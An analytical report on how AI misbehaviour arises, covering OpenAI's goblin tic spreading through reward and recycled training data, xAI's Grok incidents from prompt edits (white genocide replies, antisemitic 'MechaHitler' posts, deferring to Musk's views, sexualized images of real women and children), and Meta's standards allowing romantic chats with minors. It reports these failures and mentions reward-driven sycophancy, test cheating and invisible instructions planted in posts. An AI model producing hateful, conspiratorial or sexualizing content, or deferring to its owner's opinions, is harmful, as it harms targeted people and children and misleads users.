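Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability relative to the others. A reward can make the trait more common without targeting it, as long as answers with the trait get higher rewards on average.

Suppose 10% of answers mention goblins, and one training step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.09 and of every other answer by 0.99. The share that mention goblins rises to 10.9%. If those answers keep the same relative advantage, their share reaches about 43% after 20 steps. A trait that never appears can't grow this way, so the model must already have mentioned goblins occasionally.

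Soubki and colleagues also trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. Following suggestions had helped it earn reward, whereas ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may only have appeared in the kind of playful answer that scored well.

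The obvious check on this is to replace "goblin" with "problem" in an answer and score both versions, but OpenAI did not report doing so. If the scores were the same, the reward was responding to the playful style, and the model learned the word as part of that style.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the model uses the same weights under every prompt, so training it under one prompt can change its answers under others.

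Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cited OpenAI's account as their motivation for testing how far a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others. They trained 15 versions of each of two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", with a different system prompt for each version, then measured how often each version used the word under other prompts. They repeated this with sycophancy, shortened reasoning and cheating on coding tests, for 120 trained models in all. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Generally, a habit spread further when the training prompt affected the model's internal activity in much the same way as having no system prompt. The correlation between a prompt's distance from this default and how confined the habit stayed to its training prompt was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in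 the other.

The habit was mostly confined to a playful persona, which is probably close to Nerdy. The goblin rate under that prompt was about 62 percentage points above the average under other prompts. OpenAI's numbers are similar, with heavy use under Nerdy and light use under other personalities. Those other personalities still accounted for a third of goblin mentions because they produced 97.5% of responses.

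Zhao and colleagues found that a habit trained under a particular prompt spread more widely if the model had already been trained on another habit with no system prompt, even when the two habits were unrelated. Personality training may therefore become harder to contain over time at a company that trains each model partly on the last one's outputs. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so they can't show how much of the spread in OpenAI's models happened this way.

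### From one model's answers to the next model's lessons

OpenAI describes a second route, in which answers from reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The loop runs as follows:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers, some of which contain goblins.
2. The model produces goblins more often.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning.
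4. A model trained on those examples says "goblin" more readily, including where nobody asked for a nerdy style.

Training on these examples teaches the habit even without the reward that produced them. If an ideal answer about tax law mentions a goblin, the next model learns such mentions as part of how to write about tax law.

OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other verbal tics, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

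This explains how GPT-5.5 could keep the habit after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with that personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI has shown that the contaminated examples existed, but not how much they contributed. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still used the Nerdy reward, which could have produced the same result without any recycled data.

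### What each repair shows

Retiring the Nerdy personality visibly reduced GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins, but it would have done so whatever had caused the habit. If former Nerdy users began getting goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds with no change to the model's weights. The drop confirms that the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, but GPT-5.5 is the better test of what caused them.

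Removing the reward could be much more informative, since a later model trained without it should lose the habit if OpenAI is right. But OpenAI also filtered the training data, and it announced both repairs together in a post on X, *Goblin and related magical mentions were overrewarded in training* (2026). If goblins disappear from later models, that alone won't show which repair was responsible.

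The filter may also hide some of the evidence. *Where the goblins came from* describes it as removing data with creature words, while the X post limits it to creatures in irrelevant contexts. Both versions target the words, so the playful style that earned the reward could survive in examples that mention no creatures. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model passed a behavior to another through sequences of numbers, so filtering out telltale words doesn't guarantee that a trait is gone.

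The last repair was an instruction in Codex's system prompt, which users noticed on April 28, 2026, in code that OpenAI had published. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes the instruction, which appears twice and bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Like the patch for flattery, the instruction can't show what caused the habit. OpenAI also published a command that removes the goblin lines when launching Codex, so anyone could see what the model did without them.

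The instruction prompted outsiders to attempt their own diagnoses just before OpenAI gave its explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes roughly an hour of tests at a high reasoning setting. Asked ten times to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post concluded that the evidence counted against training as the cause and slightly favored a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

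The tests checked whether the model thought of goblins when asked about creatures, but the habit was to call a bug or a legal clause a goblin. Ten samples are also too few, because a habit that appears in 5% of answers would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time. Arena, a site that evaluates AI models, found the increase most noticeable when GPT-5.5 was not in its high-thinking mode, according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026).

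Arena's data were the best outside evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post in which Arena noted that it had no anti-goblin instruction, and GPT-5.5 still used the words more. So the ban did not cause the habit. The same data count against a commenter's theory that a fault in the Codex software was responsible, as does the fact that ChatGPT users had been seeing goblins for months.

### What OpenAI did not publish

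Arena could confirm the habit but not its cause, since only OpenAI has the reward scores and training data. The missing experiment is a retraining run without the Nerdy reward. Ideally, OpenAI would train four versions of a model, one for each combination of with or without the reward and with or without the recycled goblin examples, then count how often each mentions goblins in answers to the same prompts. Smaller models might be enough, because the aim is only to find which change made the difference.

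Bogdanovici's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists other gaps in OpenAI's account, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and how much the prompt, the reward and the recycled data each contributed. The absolute rate matters because a 175% rise could mean that goblins went from one answer in a million to fewer than three in a million. OpenAI also doesn't explain the first rise, in GPT-5.1, separately from the later ones, and says the habit may have started earlier.

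Even so, the evidence very strongly supports a training failure, and the Nerdy reward is the most likely origin. It is still unknown how much of GPT-5.5's habit came directly from that reward.

### Whether a rule could have forbidden it

OpenAI could write the Codex prompt's list of banned creatures, which included goblins and pigeons, only because it had already seen the problem. Nobody drafting a specification in 2025 would have thought to include such a ban.

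A general rule against pointless metaphors would cover more, but it would be hard to apply because the fault is in how often goblins appear, which is mostly not the case with flattery. A single goblin is harmless, and OpenAI admits it can even be charming. A model answering one user has no access to its conversations with everyone else, so it can't count how often it has used the word. A grader that checks one answer at a time against the rules, as in Guo and Wolfe's compliance tests, could reasonably pass nearly every answer that mentions a goblin. Under the Nerdy prompt, which demanded playful language, the model was arguably following instructions when it mentioned them.

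A written limit on repetition would therefore need a test across many answers. Wu and colleagues propose two measures: the share of responses that contain an expression, and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. Most mentions of frogs would not have counted under the second measure. A developer could also give the old and new models the same prompts and look for any word whose use rises sharply, without guessing the word in advance.

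Counting words would miss habits that don't show up as particular words. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people caught the goblin habit only because it involved a single searchable noun. A similar leak might change how often a model calls a tool or how it frames an ambiguous question. The essay suggests that such leaks are much more common than the ones people notice, but gives no count.

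## Grok in 2025: outputs that followed edits to its instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. In February, May and July 2025, Grok gave answers that embarrassed the company, and each time xAI blamed Grok's instructions rather than its training. That explanation is convincing for February and May. For July it probably identifies what changed, but it leaves out the model's own part in what happened.

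Anyone on X, the social network that Musk also owns, can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply. People can also use Grok as a private chat assistant, and programmers can send text to the model from their own software through an API. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, publishes prompts for both the assistant and the @grok bot.

### February: a line that users could read

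In February, X users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had recently been naming the two men as leading sources of misinformation on X. Users could find the instruction because xAI deliberately let them view the prompt.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the line was real. Fortune (2025) reported on February 24 that he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the person was a former OpenAI employee who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

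This diagnosis is about as certain as such a diagnosis can be, because the instruction describes the behavior almost exactly, users read it while it was in force, and the company admitted to it.

But removing the line may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the model's output. Grok's searches might also have been returning different sources by then. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about its other ways of controlling Grok.

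### May: a subject that Grok kept raising

On May 14, @grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Grok provided them, then added comments about attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

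xAI explained itself late on Thursday, in a statement that Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to xAI, this broke its internal policies and got around its code review. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

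xAI did not publish the instruction. The nearest thing is a text that Grok produced for Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist, which Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reprints. In it, Grok was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the baseball reply perfectly, but a chatbot can easily invent a prompt that fits what it has just been doing. Tufekci raised this possibility herself, and Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted that the wording was verbatim.

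On May 15, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews and suggested that people might have manipulated the number for political reasons. The Decoder thought this could be a side effect of the same edit, if the edit also encouraged Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. But the South Africa replies had already stopped by then. If xAI had fully restored the old prompt on Wednesday, the Holocaust answer needs another explanation, and xAI had not given one by the time of The Decoder's article.

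### Why a prompt edit fits

Grok's behavior in May began suddenly, which counts against slow drift in the training data. But a company can also replace a model's weights overnight, and ChatGPT's flattery in April had begun almost as abruptly.

It also seems to have affected only one product, since the replies that people reported came from the @grok account. A training fault should affect every product that uses the same weights, so it should be limited to one product only if that product has its own model.

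The speed of Grok's recovery is further evidence that an edit to its instructions caused the behavior. Grok stopped mentioning South Africa within hours, while OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. Editing a line of text is the easiest way to change a model's behavior that quickly.

These signs are strongest together, but even then they don't prove that someone edited the prompt. In 2024, Anthropic identified the parts of Claude's internal activity that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. This version, called "Golden Gate Claude", worked the bridge into love stories and advice on spending $10. A company could turn such a change on for one product and off again as quickly as a prompt edit. But making the change takes far more work than typing a sentence, and two computer scientists told 404 Media that a prompt edit is what you would use to change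 a bot quickly with no regard for side effects. Given xAI's admission as well, a prompt edit is by far the most likely cause.

It is much less clear who made the edit. In *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had shared a misleading post about murdered white farmers the day before. Grok had corrected the post when users asked about it. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him.

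### July: old instructions return

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company edited Grok's published prompt. It added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). According to PolitiFact, it also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

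By July 8, @grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with people who seemed to be celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods, it named Adolf Hitler. Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI deleted that day.

xAI gave a different explanation that Friday night. A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces the statement at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated some code "upstream" of the @grok bot, and this unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions to what the bot received. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled @grok at about 3:13 PM, roughly 16 hours after the update. xAI wrote that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and had affected none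 of its other services.

The old list had 11 instructions. After running what it called "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI blamed three of them:

- speak bluntly, and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in the reply
- answer as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already said.

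According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. The second line in particular led it to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

The mirroring instruction would have affected most of what @grok did. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the bot, found that 79.8% of requests to it are replies within existing threads. In a thread full of slurs, matching the tone means using slurs too.

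xAI's account is more precise than OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's flattery because it names the sentences at fault. But xAI published no figures on how many threads it tested or how often each version of the prompt produced hateful replies. Removing one line at a time can also mislead. If either of two lines is enough to cause the behavior, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. xAI would have had to test the lines in combination to detect this, and it didn't say whether it did.

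The best outside support for xAI's explanation comes from comparing the public and private versions of Grok. *No Grok No*, a LessWrong post from July 9, noted that by all reports the private Grok was behaving normally while the public one was not. The post appeared before xAI's explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced that observation.

The quick end to the incident is not good evidence of its cause this time, because xAI switched the bot off, which would have stopped the posts whatever had caused them. The company also made several other changes around the same time. It deleted the old list and the "politically incorrect" line, and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. xAI did rerun simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the worst replies, which is a better check than watching the repaired bot, but it did not publish the results.

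### Which explanations can be true together

Musk himself gave several explanations. On July 9 he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes him later blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. On July 12, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he complained that it was hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". He said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

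Most of this is compatible with xAI's account, because the causes explain different things about the same reply. The old instructions can explain what changed on the night of July 7, users and their threads can explain where much of the hateful material came from, and the weights can explain how far Grok went along with it.

xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is true if it means only that nobody changed the weights that night. It is false if it means that the weights didn't matter. None of the 11 instructions mentions Hitler or Jews. A model with a firmer disposition against hate speech could have followed them by being blunt and chatty, and still refused to praise Hitler. This would make July partly a training failure, which the old instructions exposed.

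Musk's remark about the foundation model is weaker evidence for this than it looks. He was also complaining about left-wing answers, so he may mostly have been describing his trouble getting the model to express the politics he wanted.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, thought a change in training was more likely than a prompt edit. In *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he told Engadget that relying on one prompt line to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". *No Grok No* likewise argued that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both seem to have been right about that line, which xAI didn't list among the causes. But both arguments were made without knowledge of the old list, which is much more provocative than that line, so their case for a change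 in training is now weaker.

User provocation explains some of the posts but not all of them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that some antisemitic comments appeared without clear context or prompting. The line about offending people could explain those better than the line about tone. But it is hard to be sure that a reply was unprompted, because people can put invisible instructions in a post, as *No Grok No* points out.

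xAI called the old instructions deprecated, so it had presumably used them before, apparently without the same trouble. They may have caused trouble that few people noticed, or something else may have changed by July, either in the weights or in the rest of the prompt. A commenter quoted in *No Grok No* reported that a large edit two days earlier had removed lines urging caution about X posts and web results. If so, the old instructions may have been dangerous only in combination with the new prompt.

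xAI could test this by running the same threads through four versions of the bot: the prompt from before and after the weekend, each with and without the old list. Repeating the test on an older model would show whether the weights had changed in a way that mattered. Outsiders could attempt something similar through the API now that they have the list, though they would have to guess how xAI assembled the rest of the input.

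### Outside tests of Grok's prompts

The New York Times ran an experiment of this kind on Grok's politics, which The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. If the model was the same throughout, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt.

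One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, which encouraged it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes an exception to the trend immediately after the MechaHitler posts.

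The totals alone are fairly weak evidence of an overall shift. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, a split at least that lopsided toward the right would happen by chance about 16% of the time, assuming each answer was equally likely to move either way. The division by topic and the change in wording between prompts are harder to explain by chance. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that lacks xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This suggests that much of the public bot's slant came from its prompt.

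The experiment provides less evidence about the Hitler posts. The Times used published prompts, which didn't include the old list, and asked standalone questions, so Grok had no hateful thread to mirror. The experiment shows that a few lines can shift Grok's politics, which makes xAI's explanation of the July posts more plausible, but it doesn't test that explanation.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that can detect an edited prompt from a chatbot's answers alone. They asked Grok 4 general questions about politics, society and religion, repeating each one under its published prompt and under a version that they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the lists for each prompt, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and calculated the similarity

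s = cos(μ₁, μ₂),

which is close to 1 when the two sets of answers are much alike. To find out whether s was lower than chance would explain, they shuffled the answers to each question between the two groups many times and recalculated it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a similarity as low as the real one, they concluded that the prompts differed.

In 50 trials with Grok 4, the test detected all 37 edits and raised no false alarms in the 13 trials without an edit. But even typos in a prompt can set it off. It also assumes that the model stays the same, so it can't distinguish a new prompt from new weights. An outsider who had been sampling @grok every hour in May could have used the test to date the change, but not to show what xAI had changed. Kröger and Barkett couldn't try it on the May prompt because xAI had never released the text.

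Comparing products helps diagnose such incidents. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument that migration harms an ethnic group's genetic interests. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100, with a mean of 33.2. About a week later, they all fell between 70 and 75. The mean rating through the API was 24.8 both times. Between the two rounds, Musk reposted a claim that xAI was updating Grok's system prompts, but the company did not document any update.

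Since the API answers hadn't changed, xAI probably altered something specific to the web version, though not necessarily the prompt. A separate model, Grok 4 Fast, gave the argument a 70 in all 20 API runs later that month, very close to the new web score, so xAI may have begun sending web users to a different model. Scarso and colleagues list this kind of routing among the possible influences on a chatbot's answers, but say they don't know what caused the jump.

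### Grok 4 and its search results

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after it shut down the @grok bot. The new model soon began calling itself MechaHitler too, but for a different reason. When users asked for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the internet and found the viral meme about the earlier posts. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation from July 15.

This is a clear case of contaminated context. The earlier incident had left many web pages linking Grok to the name, and a new model retrieved them through its search tool. Grok could pick up the name without any change to its weights, whereas the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread from one model to the next through training data.

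Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions. When the news agency AFP asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it reviewed Musk's posts before answering. It did this for certain questions but not for most, according to AFP's report on SpaceDaily. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok's official instructions didn't tell it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that because xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought.

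Contaminated context is only part of that diagnosis. The search tool worked as intended and returned real posts by Musk. The fault was that Grok searched for his views and deferred to them, a tendency that probably came from training. xAI seems to have agreed, because it wrote in the published prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

In the meantime, xAI patched both problems by adding instructions for Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and to distrust outside sources about its own identity. As with OpenAI's patch for flattery, a new instruction can suppress a behavior that the old prompt didn't cause.

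Outsiders could diagnose the Musk searches with unusual confidence because Grok 4 displayed its searches as it worked. In May, Tufekci could only ask Grok to explain itself, which provides much weaker evidence.

### When the prompt is the rulebook

OpenAI had published a rule against flattery, which its model broke. Grok's main public rules in 2025 were its system prompts. Editing a system prompt changes both the model's input and the developer's written guidance, so it is harder than in OpenAI's case to tell whether a prompt edit or a specification gap caused an incident.

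In February, for example, Grok did what its public instructions required. Someone who treated the prompt as the specification would conclude that the specification was wrong. xAI said that one employee had written the sentence and that it had never been company policy. Which view is right depends on whether anyone with the authority to set the rules had approved the sentence, and outsiders can't tell that from the prompt's text.

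In May, xAI said the edit violated its "internal policies and core values". If those policies clearly ruled out Grok's replies about South Africa, the written guidance was sound and the edit overrode it. This is very plausible, since no sensible policy would require a chatbot to bring up farm attacks when users ask about baseball. But people outside the company could not read the policies, so they had to rely on xAI's description of them.

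The July incident involved both a harness fault and bad written guidance. The code gave Grok rules that xAI had already withdrawn, and those rules conflicted. One required Grok to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", while another required it to reflect the tone of the post. Grok couldn't do both in a hateful thread, and the list didn't specify which rule took priority. Fixing the code removed the list, but the conflict would also have been a specification gap any time xAI used the list on purpose.

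xAI deliberately included the "politically incorrect" line. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still encouraged such claims but now required empirical evidence for them. So the Times was at least partly measuring xAI's policy when it found Grok's answers moving right under these prompts. Grok wasn't malfunctioning by following that policy, though someone may object to the policy itself.

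### What a published prompt lets outsiders check

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) collects dated edits from the prompt repository. These and the weekend edits show how quickly the rules changed in July.

| July 2025 | Edit to the published prompts |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | Added: assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and don't shy away from well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect |
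| 8–9 | Deleted: the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 12 | Added: responses "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
| 15 | Deleted: "You never parrot the crap from context", along with a line about humor. Added: answers must come from independent analysis |

A record like this lets anyone rerun old prompts, as the Times did in its experiment. It also offers clues about what staff believed. The instruction not to parrot context seems intended to prevent the mirroring that xAI had blamed for the Hitler posts.

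But in July the published prompt led people to suspect the wrong sentence. Willison noticed that the line about not being afraid to offend did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison also criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. Automatic publishing might still have missed the old list if it had copied only the main prompt file, because the faulty code added the list separately. A reliable record would have to include all the text the model received for each reply, including the thread and any search results.

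In May, the researcher Renée DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* called for public prompts with a version history, but warned that xAI's promise to publish its own prompts could turn out to be "transparency theater". The repository has been more useful than that, because it documents xAI's stated rules and makes some experiments possible. But it doesn't show whether @grok was running under those rules at a particular moment, and it contains nothing about the training that may have kept Grok's answers about Musk soft in April.

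## When the written rules allowed the behavior: Meta's chatbots and Grok's images

Each of Grok's 2025 incidents had an obvious possible cause, because someone had recently changed its instructions. In two later scandals, over Meta's flirtatious chatbots and Grok's sexualized images, the companies' own rules permitted at least part of the behavior.

### What Meta's standards permitted

Meta offers AI chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all of which it owns. Its internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot behaviors staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training these products. The news agency Reuters revealed the document in August 2025, and Global News carried the report in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

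The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children they were attractive. One approved example was a gushing compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old. But the chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualizes children. Meta declined to share the updated document.

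Other parts of the standards also banned a kind of content and then allowed much of it. Meta's assistant could not use hate speech, but it could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could write a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. The passages on children resemble the rest of the document, so they are less likely to have been stray sentences.

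### Why compliance is not a training failure

A training failure occurs when a model departs from adequate guidance. Suppose a contractor grades two replies to a 14-year-old who has a crush on a chatbot character. One reply plays along, and the other kindly changes the subject. Under Meta's standards, the contractor should mark both as acceptable. A model that learns from such grades to play along has learned what the standards allowed, and more training on the same grades would not correct it.

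But the standards didn't require chatbots to flirt, and by their own wording they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. Permission only removes a penalty, so something else must favor the romantic reply. As an invented example, suppose training scores each reply on how engaging it is and subtracts 0.5 if it breaks a written rule. The romantic reply scores 0.8 for engagement, and changing the subject scores 0.6.

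| Written rule | Romantic reply | Change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids romance with minors | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Permits it | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Allowing romance reverses the result, even though nobody asked for it. Meta has not published the rewards it used in training, so outsiders can't tell whether rewarding engagement had this effect or whether the tendency came from something else, such as romantic fiction in the pretraining data.

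The standards also can't explain everything Meta's chatbots did. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that they engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages and produced graphic sexual descriptions of young children. That would have broken even the standards' weak limit. In those conversations, the training or the product's controls failed to enforce an existing rule, and Stone acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent.

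### What Meta conceded by calling the passages errors

Meta called the passages in its written guidance erroneous, so by its own account it had a specification gap. It could no longer say that a chatbot flirting with a teenager had simply malfunctioned.

Meta effectively conceded that its two sets of written rules contradicted each other when it called parts of its standards inconsistent with its policies. A contractor could follow the standards and still violate the policies. The standards probably affected the models' behavior more, because Meta wrote them for the people building and training the models.

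"Error" could mean a drafting slip that nobody noticed in 200 pages, or a decision that Meta later regretted. Better proofreading would catch only the slip, because the people who made a bad decision could keep approving it in review. US Senator Ed Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* called the passage's inclusion "inexplicable" given who had reportedly approved it.

Internal messages suggest that Meta decided to let minors use romantic chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages for a lawsuit against the company, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18, and its global safety head agreed. That March, employees wrote that staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s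 would be allowed to use, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls.

People at Meta were discussing romance and minors more than a year before Reuters published the standards. But none of the messages the state cited were written by Zuckerberg, and they don't show who drafted the passages. Some help Meta. In one, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed to this message as evidence of what Zuckerberg had actually directed.

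Even the message that helps Meta is consistent with a deliberate compromise that let chatbots be romantic with minors but not explicit. The standards set roughly the same limit. Meta therefore more likely allowed the romantic behavior deliberately than by mistake, although the messages that Reuters describes don't settle the question.

### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok to alter photos of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. As Lawfare describes, a user could do this by publicly replying to the person in the photo with a request as simple as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the image where the victim would see it.

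The New York Times (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that just over three million of Grok's images, or 65% of the total, were sexualized. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

A sudden prompt edit is an unlikely cause this time. In January, Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that xAI had last updated Grok's published safety instructions two months earlier. People had been using @grok to make sexual deepfakes since the summer of 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Lawfare reports that requests surged once it became clear that Grok would carry them out, reaching 6,700 an hour by some researchers' estimates.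 The surge explains the timing of the incident, but not why Grok complied.

### What xAI told Grok to assume

*Safety Instructions*, a copy that GitHub user pre63 made in December 2025, shows the rules at the head of Grok 4's system prompt. They took priority over all other instructions and banned creating child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. But Grok was to refuse only requests that showed "clear intent" to do something on the banned list. Otherwise it was to "assume good intent", and the first example was that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply underage. Belanger quotes the same lines from xAI's own repository.

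The statement about those words is literally true, because some teenagers are 18 or 19. The fault lies in what Grok should do when it isn't sure. Let p be the chance that the person in a requested sexual image is a child, H the harm of making the image if so, and B the cost of refusing if the person is an adult and the request was otherwise fine. Refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H).

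If H is 99 times B, which is surely too low, Grok should refuse whenever p is above 1%. The word "teenage" alone would usually raise p well above that. Yet the instructions treated the word as too little evidence to worry about.

The second example under "assume good intent", that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent, is a much better use of the default. If a fraudulent invoice does four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, refusing is justified only when the chance of fraud is above 20%, and few requests for invoices would be that suspicious. One default can't suit both examples because the harm from wrongly assuming good intent is so different.

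An assumption that is nearly always right can still produce many errors when it is applied to enough cases. If both estimates from the Center for Countering Digital Hate are accurate, about 0.8% of the sexualized images showed children. Assuming that everyone pictured was an adult would have been right for more than 99% of the images but wrong for about 23,000.

Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells AI safeguards, told Belanger that "clear intent" isn't something a chatbot can act on, because users can easily hide what they want. He also pointed out that someone with good intentions can get a bad image. A swimming school might ask for an advertisement and receive a revealing picture of a child, if the model's training images linked swimming lessons with such pictures. Even a perfect test of the user's intent would miss this, but a check on the finished image could catch it.

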